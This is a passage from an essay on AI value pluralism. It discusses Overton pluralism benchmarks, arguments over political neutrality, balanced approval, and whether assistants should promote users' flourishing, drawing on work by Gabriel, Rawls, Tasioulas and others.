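In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) interpret the lost diversity more favourably. They asked the original and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B 434 contested yes-or-no questions, sampled five responses to each, and had GPT-4 classify the responses as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The original model mostly took one side, while the aligned model mostly presented both, in responses about eleven times as long. The content that the aligned model left out was usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment removes poor answers and combines the good ones, so models lose distributional pluralism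 and gain Overton pluralism.

This is compatible with the survey results, because a multiple-choice survey forces a model to pick one option, and a model that tends to answer "both" will do badly on it. Answering "both" is only a limited gain, though, because it covers just two positions and most disagreements about how to live have more.

### Measuring and training Overton pluralism

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully models cover the Overton window. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well responses from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with distinct viewpoints, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its group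 rated the response at least 4 on average.

Coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints in W(x)

They found six viewpoints on gun control. A response that represented only two of them, support for stricter laws and a mixed position, would score 2/6, or 0.33. About two-thirds of participants held one of those two views, so the same response would score 0.66 on a version that weights viewpoints by popularity. A developer who chooses the weighted score therefore has less reason to represent the views of small minorities.

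The models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. The more pluralistic models tended to be those that people in an earlier study by Westwood and colleagues had judged more politically slanted (r = −0.41 between pluralism and neutrality). Poole-Dayan and colleagues explain that a model can seem neutral by giving one bland, centrist answer that leaves minorities out, while a model that covers more views may seem biased. That is plausible, but the correlation rests on seven models, could easily be due to chance, and covers only the 15 political questions. Nobody had rated answers to the other 45 questions for slant, though these, some of them about work, religion and family, are closer to the accountant's question.

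Developers can also train for coverage directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded a model for matching as many perspectives as possible on a reference list, and gave it a smaller reward for keeping its own perspectives distinct. Without the second reward, the model wrote longer and longer responses to pick up extra matches. On their main test of coverage, training raised the score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 21.0 to 47.2, while the much larger GPT-5.4, prompted to give several perspectives, scored 39.2. On an adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 still scored slightly higher than the trained model (0.441 to 0.428). These results suggest that coverage is fairly easy to improve once someone has supplied a list of perspectives. A language model wrote the reference list and people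 reviewed it, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favour the values of majority groups.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues use "reasonable" differently from Rawls. For Rawls, a doctrine is reasonable if its adherents accept fair terms of cooperation, however few they are. For Sorensen and colleagues, an answer can be reasonable because many people agree with it, although they allow developers to add restrictions, for example for safety. A tiny contemplative order's doctrine could therefore be reasonable in Rawls's sense but fall outside the Overton window, while a popular movement's proposal to impose a state religion could fall inside the window but be unreasonable in Rawls's sense. So Rawls's argument for neutrality does not automatically apply to Overton pluralism.

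If the window is too narrow, it excludes minorities. Each question in the benchmark had about 60 respondents, so on average fewer than one of them would have held a view that 1% of people hold. The view that the accountant should enter the monastery might well be that rare. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none that defined the window separately for a country or social group. A window based on American opinion may be a poor guide for a user in Thailand, where many men spend time as monks.

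A window that is too wide produces false balance, in which a model presents weak views as if they were as credible as strong ones. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) asked models questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o classified 68.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses as setting out several viewpoints instead. Human rights are Gabriel's most promising candidate for global agreement, so a model that treats them as one opinion among several weakens the consensus he hopes to build on.

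Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring coverage and also validity, the share of a model's answers that fall inside the window. If a model gives the accountant eight answers, including all four reasonable ones, its coverage is 1 but its validity is only 0.5. Measuring validity penalises padding, but it still relies on someone having drawn the window correctly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could also state how much support each answer has. That would reduce false balance, but telling the accountant that only 10% of adults would enter the monastery may push them towards the majority view.

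Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask what counts as reasonable "and for whom", and object to treating pluralism as listing opinions. They want models to reason from social roles, each with its own duties and knowledge. An abbot, a spouse and an employer would each notice something different about the accountant's plan, and the accountant would benefit from knowing which of them was speaking. But someone has to choose the roles, and Ratto and colleagues accept that this is a governance decision.

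### Whether political neutrality is possible

Sorensen is also a co-author of the paper by Fisher and colleagues, which argues that true political neutrality is impossible. They give these reasons:

- Neutrality itself affirms certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
- There is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because moderate views are a position too.
- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
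- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
- Models learn from biased data and biased raters, and a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a particular response.

These reasons count against different kinds of neutrality. The point about inaction rules out neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up. The point about tolerance shows that neutrality depends on values, which Rawls also accepted. The point about verification is weaker, since a designer's reasons can be neutral even if outsiders cannot prove it. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance. Their argument therefore rules out a model with no values and no influence, but a company can still refuse to design its chatbot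 around one view of the good life.

Fisher and colleagues also think neutrality is worth approximating, and they borrow from Raz the idea that it comes in degrees. They propose eight techniques with politics in mind, and the table applies them to the accountant's question.

| Technique | What the accountant gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Unhelpful |
| Avoidance | Facts about how monasteries admit people | Frustrating, and facts can look like endorsement |
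| Reasonable pluralism | The four answers in the window | Long, and "reasonable" is contentious |
| Output transparency | One recommendation with a label stating its bias | The recommendation may still sway the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | Ignores the accountant's own beliefs |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that mirrors the accountant's beliefs | Reinforces those beliefs |
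| System transparency | A public account of the chatbot's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different biases | Contradictory advice, and some groups may be unable to build one |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are nearly opposites, but both can arguably be called neutral. A company's promise of a neutral chatbot therefore means very little unless the company says which technique it has in mind.

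### Equal approval

Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI defines neutrality by how people on each side react to an answer. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he proposes that a model asked about a controversial topic should give the answer with "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that it fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on every side. He took the idea from Wikipedia's policy of writing articles that all the main parties to a dispute can accept as accurate accounts of their views. He bases his proposal on equal respect for people, and does not claim that their opinions are equally good or that an AI system could be free of values.

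Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 20 controversial American issues with 7,434 participants. They measured each side's average approval of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They first excluded any answer if another had higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. From the rest, they chose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

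Averaged over the 20 issues, answers written from the conservative side scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals. Answers from the liberal side scored 0.47 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals. A balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each side, scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, and was the best answer by this definition on 60% of issues. On average, then, people approved of a balanced answer only slightly less than one that agreed with them. The drop was much larger in some cases, such as 26 percentage points among conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. Some participants also complained of false balance, including one who wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

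Equal approval has an advantage over Overton pluralism, because coverage can only rise as a model adds viewpoints, while approval can fall if the answer becomes tedious or includes views people find offensive. But it still leaves the problem of defining what is reasonable, because someone has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five. He would include groups whose views are widely held or have serious consequences for many people, and he calls this choice perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal.

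The definition also fits politics better than personal advice. Citizens have to share one abortion law, so each side has a claim to a fair hearing. But if the accountant enters the monastery, nobody else has to, so it is not obvious why the model's answer should need the approval of people who would never consider going.

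## Whether AI should promote human flourishing

When a decision affects only the user, an assistant could aim at what is good for that user instead of balancing opinions. Gabriel considers this in his 2020 paper, before he turns to disagreement between groups. He imagines one person with one AI agent and asks whether the agent should follow the person's instructions, intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, or moral values.

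Gabriel gives three main reasons why revealed preferences are not enough to guide AI. People want things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or too little concern for the future. They also have preferences about other people, and some of these are malicious. And preferences adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had few opportunities may come to want very little. Inferring preferences from behaviour is also technically difficult, because many different goals can explain the same action. If a lawyer stays at the office until midnight, an observer cannot tell whether the cause is ambition, debt or fear of the boss.

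Asking people what they want does not solve these problems, since people can also intend things that are irrational or harmful. Giving them better information corrects some mistakes, but Gabriel follows David Hume in thinking that a fully informed person who reasons well about means can still have any goal, including self-destructive ones.

Gabriel is more favourable to aligning AI with well-being, by which he means what is best for a person "objectively speaking". The most widespread accounts of well-being include health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He writes that this approach has "much to recommend it", because an AI system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves and would be less likely to harm others. He treats not acting against human interests, like safety, as a rough boundary condition for acceptable AI.

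Gabriel thinks well-being is incomplete as a goal. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal. Well-being also doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether future people and animals count. Gabriel therefore prefers moral principles, which can let users direct an AI within objective limits. His position is neither preference satisfaction nor strict neutrality, since anyone who applies those limits needs some view of what is good for people.

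### Counting blades of grass

Gabriel gives the example of a person who devotes their life to counting the blades of grass in a field, at the expense of their relationships and health. Some philosophers hold that reason applies to goals as well as means, so they consider this life irrational because its goal is worthless. Gabriel doesn't adopt this view because he finds it too contested and vague to guide AI. Rawls had used a similar example in *A Theory of Justice* but concluded that a life built around counting grass is good for a man if that really is what he enjoys.

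Suppose the grass counter asks an assistant for a schedule to finish counting the field by winter. The table gives two versions of this case. Gabriel does not say what an assistant should do, so the last row is an inference from his boundary condition.

| What the assistant follows | He counts at weekends | He counts all day, skips meals and no longer sees his friends |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Writes the schedule | Writes the schedule |
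| Informed preferences | Writes the schedule | Tells him what the counting costs him, then writes the schedule if he still wants it |
| Perfectionism | May suggest a better hobby | May argue that the project is worthless, and may decline to help |
| Gabriel's view | Writes the schedule | Will not plan days without meals; unclear about the friends |

A perfectionist assistant could be gentle about this, for instance by suggesting that he count orchids for a botanist. It would still differ from Gabriel's in the weekend case, where the hobby is pointless but harmless. On Gabriel's view, the assistant has no reason to object to a harmless pursuit, however silly, so the view departs from neutrality only when the pursuit damages the person.

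How far it departs depends on what counts as damage. Social relationships are among the goods Gabriel lists, so on a strict reading the assistant could not help the grass counter give up his friends. It also could not help someone live as a hermit, though hermits have a recognised place in several religions. The boundary condition is much easier to defend if it covers only serious harm, such as starvation, and leaves people free to trade the other goods against each other.

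One of Gabriel's examples of a suitable principle is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. That would leave the grass counter free to starve. An assistant could still refuse to plan a day without meals for him and respect the principle, if we distinguish between refusing to help someone and stopping them. The refusal does not prevent him from going without meals, at least while he can manage without the assistant.

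### Objective goods and agreement across countries

The Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2022) gives objective goods a larger role in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*. He criticises the view that the right thing to do is whatever best fulfils human preferences, which he suspects is close to the default among leading figures in AI. He thinks ethics is partly about which preferences to have. His examples of the elements of well-being are achievement, understanding, friendship and play.

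Tasioulas thinks goods are often incommensurable, so teaching may suit someone better than surgery without any one profession being best. He also thinks well-being consists mainly in taking part successfully in valuable pursuits, so a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would give people pleasure but not good lives. He does not conclude that an AI system should work out the best life and steer people into it. His views on incommensurability and well-being are reasons for someone who believes in objective goods to leave many choices to users, who develop their characters partly by choosing.

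Tasioulas's disagreement with neutrality is clearer in his views on policy. He thinks that if AI eliminated many jobs, a basic income would hardly be enough unless people could find the same fulfilment elsewhere, for example in art, friendship or religion. He wants developers to use AI more to improve work than to replace it. A hedonist who would be happier on a beach could fairly complain that this policy favours an active ideal of life. A neutral government could still adopt it if most people wanted to keep their jobs, but its reason would differ from his.

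Tasioulas also replies to Rawls directly, and names Gabriel's 2020 paper as an attempt to apply Rawls's approach to AI. He argues that reasonable disagreement, and the respect it calls for, are matters for ethical judgment, so nobody can use them to avoid taking a stand on ethical truth. He is right about this, and Gabriel does take a stand, since he holds that people are free and equal. But a designer can hold that view without deciding whether counting blades of grass is worthless. Tasioulas's reply therefore leaves open whether the moral basis of neutrality has to include a theory of flourishing.

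Objective goods would be a less controversial basis for AI if people everywhere recognised the same ones. The largest body of evidence on this is probably the Global Flourishing Study, which asked more than 200,000 people in 22 countries about their happiness, health, sense of meaning, character, relationships and finances. Its first results appeared in 2025. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence of both universal patterns, such as the importance of social connection and childhood experiences, and context-dependent trade-offs.

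This is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because the participants mostly described how their own lives were going. The researchers chose the questions, and the participants did not say which items matter most. A monk and a banker could both report close friendships and a strong sense of purpose even if each thought the other was wasting his life.

Even so, an overlapping consensus on a few goods is plausible. A nun and a hedonist can both value health, the nun because the body serves God and the hedonist because illness is unpleasant. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that safety, relationships, agency, making sense of life and belonging to a moral community recur as values across many cultures, though they admit that some traditions rank such values below collective stability or authority.

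Agreement of this kind would justify an assistant in mentioning sleep to the lawyer, but not in telling the lawyer how much sleep to give up for a partnership, because people who share a list of goods can weigh them very differently. On Rawls's approach, survey results could help show that a principle can win support, but not that it is fair.

### The form of values and their content

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by specifying what form a value takes and leaving its content to people. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and many co-authors, including Gabriel, want to jointly align AI systems and institutions with what people value. They say this is possible without imposing a particular vision of flourishing.

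Their main complaint is that institutions lose information about values. A user wants meaningful connection, but a recommendation system records only engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Preference data cannot prevent this, because scrolling looks the same in it whether it comes from friendship or compulsion. Written principles are too vague, since an instruction to "be helpful" does not specify whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

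Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured representations that separate values from cravings and fads and can record why someone holds a value. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants might otherwise answer "pro-life" or "pro-choice", so the interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when choosing the words. They tend to name things like kindness or support, which people on both sides can recognise.

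The grass counter is a good test of whether the grammar is neutral. The interview method defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. Counting grass may well pass, since he does it for its own sake. But Edelman and colleagues also describe a test based on the philosopher David Velleman's work, under which values are considerations that remain beneficial from many people's points of view. Honesty passes that test, but counting grass almost certainly fails. So the choice of grammar can decide whether the system treats his project as a value or as a quirk. The approach is much more open than a fixed list of goods, but a designer who picks the second test is judging which ways of life deserve to count. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

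### What a good assistant does

A third option is to align an assistant with the standards of its role. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant serving one person should meet the ideal of a good assistant, much as a tutor should meet the standards of good teaching. They argue that neither the user's preferences nor the whole of morality is a workable target for such an assistant.

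They begin from the fact that preferences change. Some changes come from learning, and an assistant can deal with those by asking what the person would want if better informed. Other changes, such as taking up a new way of life, drifting, or adapting to an oppressive home, don't make the person better informed. If an accountant enters a monastery and comes to love it, the later preferences are no more rational than the earlier ones, and an assistant can't determine from preferences alone which to serve.

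Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also claim that developers already train models on role standards without describing it that way. The raters who compare a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves. Their comparisons are therefore data about a standard, which is what developers are really aiming at.

They suggest several features of a good assistant:

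- It does not assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference in one context carries over to another.
- When options are incomparable, it helps the person make an informed choice and stays agnostic about which option is best.
- It recognises that the person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, so it may try to dissuade an angry user and may refuse to help with direct harm.

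This fits the accountant's case very well. A good assistant would explain what monastic life involves and what the accountant would give up by leaving a career, without pretending to know whether the accountant should leave. The same view explains how an assistant can raise a concern without relying on a theory of the good life. A travel agent who mentions that a cheap flight lands at three in the morning is doing the job properly, without taking a view about how to live.

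An assistant that is agnostic only about hard choices has to recognise which choices are hard. Choosing between a monastery and a career is hard on most views. Raz would probably have said that choosing between counting blades of grass and keeping one's friends is easy, but on Rawls's account the grass counter could disagree. People also have different ideals of an assistant. Some want a discreet secretary and others a frank friend, and a novice monk who wants to learn obedience may not want an assistant that strengthens his independence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide these standards collectively. That brings back the problem of finding a fair procedure, although people may agree more easily on how an assistant should behave than on how to live.

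### Flourishing on the user's terms

Laukkonen and colleagues want to make flourishing a technical target. They are researchers at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness until positive psychologists began to study what makes lives go well. They argue that a model can satisfy every safety rule and still flatter its users or leave them dependent on it. They think AI should promote flourishing as well as prevent harm, much as a doctor promotes health as well as preventing disease.

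Laukkonen and colleagues respond to the danger of paternalism by making flourishing "user-authored", meaning that users and communities decide what the system should pursue. One user can choose a chatbot that simply follows instructions, and another can choose one that holds them to their long-term goals. They distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals that someone else has set for them. They also want many organisations to offer different versions of a model, so that a parent could, for example, buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity.

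This is close to steerable pluralism, but differs in what happens when the user has requested nothing. Suppose the lawyer told the chatbot in March that they wanted to be home for dinner with their children, then in June asks for a plan to work eighty hours a week. Laukkonen and colleagues want models to be able to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. A reminder about dinner would be based on the lawyer's own goal, so most pluralists could accept it. If the lawyer had never mentioned the children or dinner, a similar remark would have to be based on the developer's idea of a good life, or at least on a guess about the lawyer's.

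The June request might also be the considered one, made after the lawyer had thought for weeks and decided that the next two years matter more for the family's future. A chatbot that always sides with the earlier or loftier goal would impose a view about which of a person's desires should have authority. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist what a user wants for the sake of the user's flourishing, and who is entitled to define flourishing, but they leave both questions open.

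Developers also have to choose measures of success before any user has authored anything. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, whether the model helps a user finish a task while building the skill to do it alone later, and whether users move from impulsive desires to reflective ones. Both are attractive measures, but they favour self-reliance and reflection. If someone wants a dinner recipe every night for thirty years and doesn't want to learn to cook, that would count as a failure on the first measure, although nothing has gone wrong from their point of view.

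Laukkonen and colleagues also decline to choose between the main theories of well-being, and propose treating pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and virtue as parts of one system. This is broader than any single theory, but it is still a contested position, because a strict hedonist denies that the other three matter in themselves. They concede that no approach to alignment can take a "view from nowhere". They therefore disagree with the pluralists mainly about users who have not said what they want from their lives.

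### What developers ask of their models

Current practice combines respect for users' choices with some concern for their good. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously, since it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2026 version, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis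 on character and virtue. It asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests while avoiding paternalism. Under either document, the lawyer could expect a remark about sleep followed by the plan. But both documents describe intentions, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.
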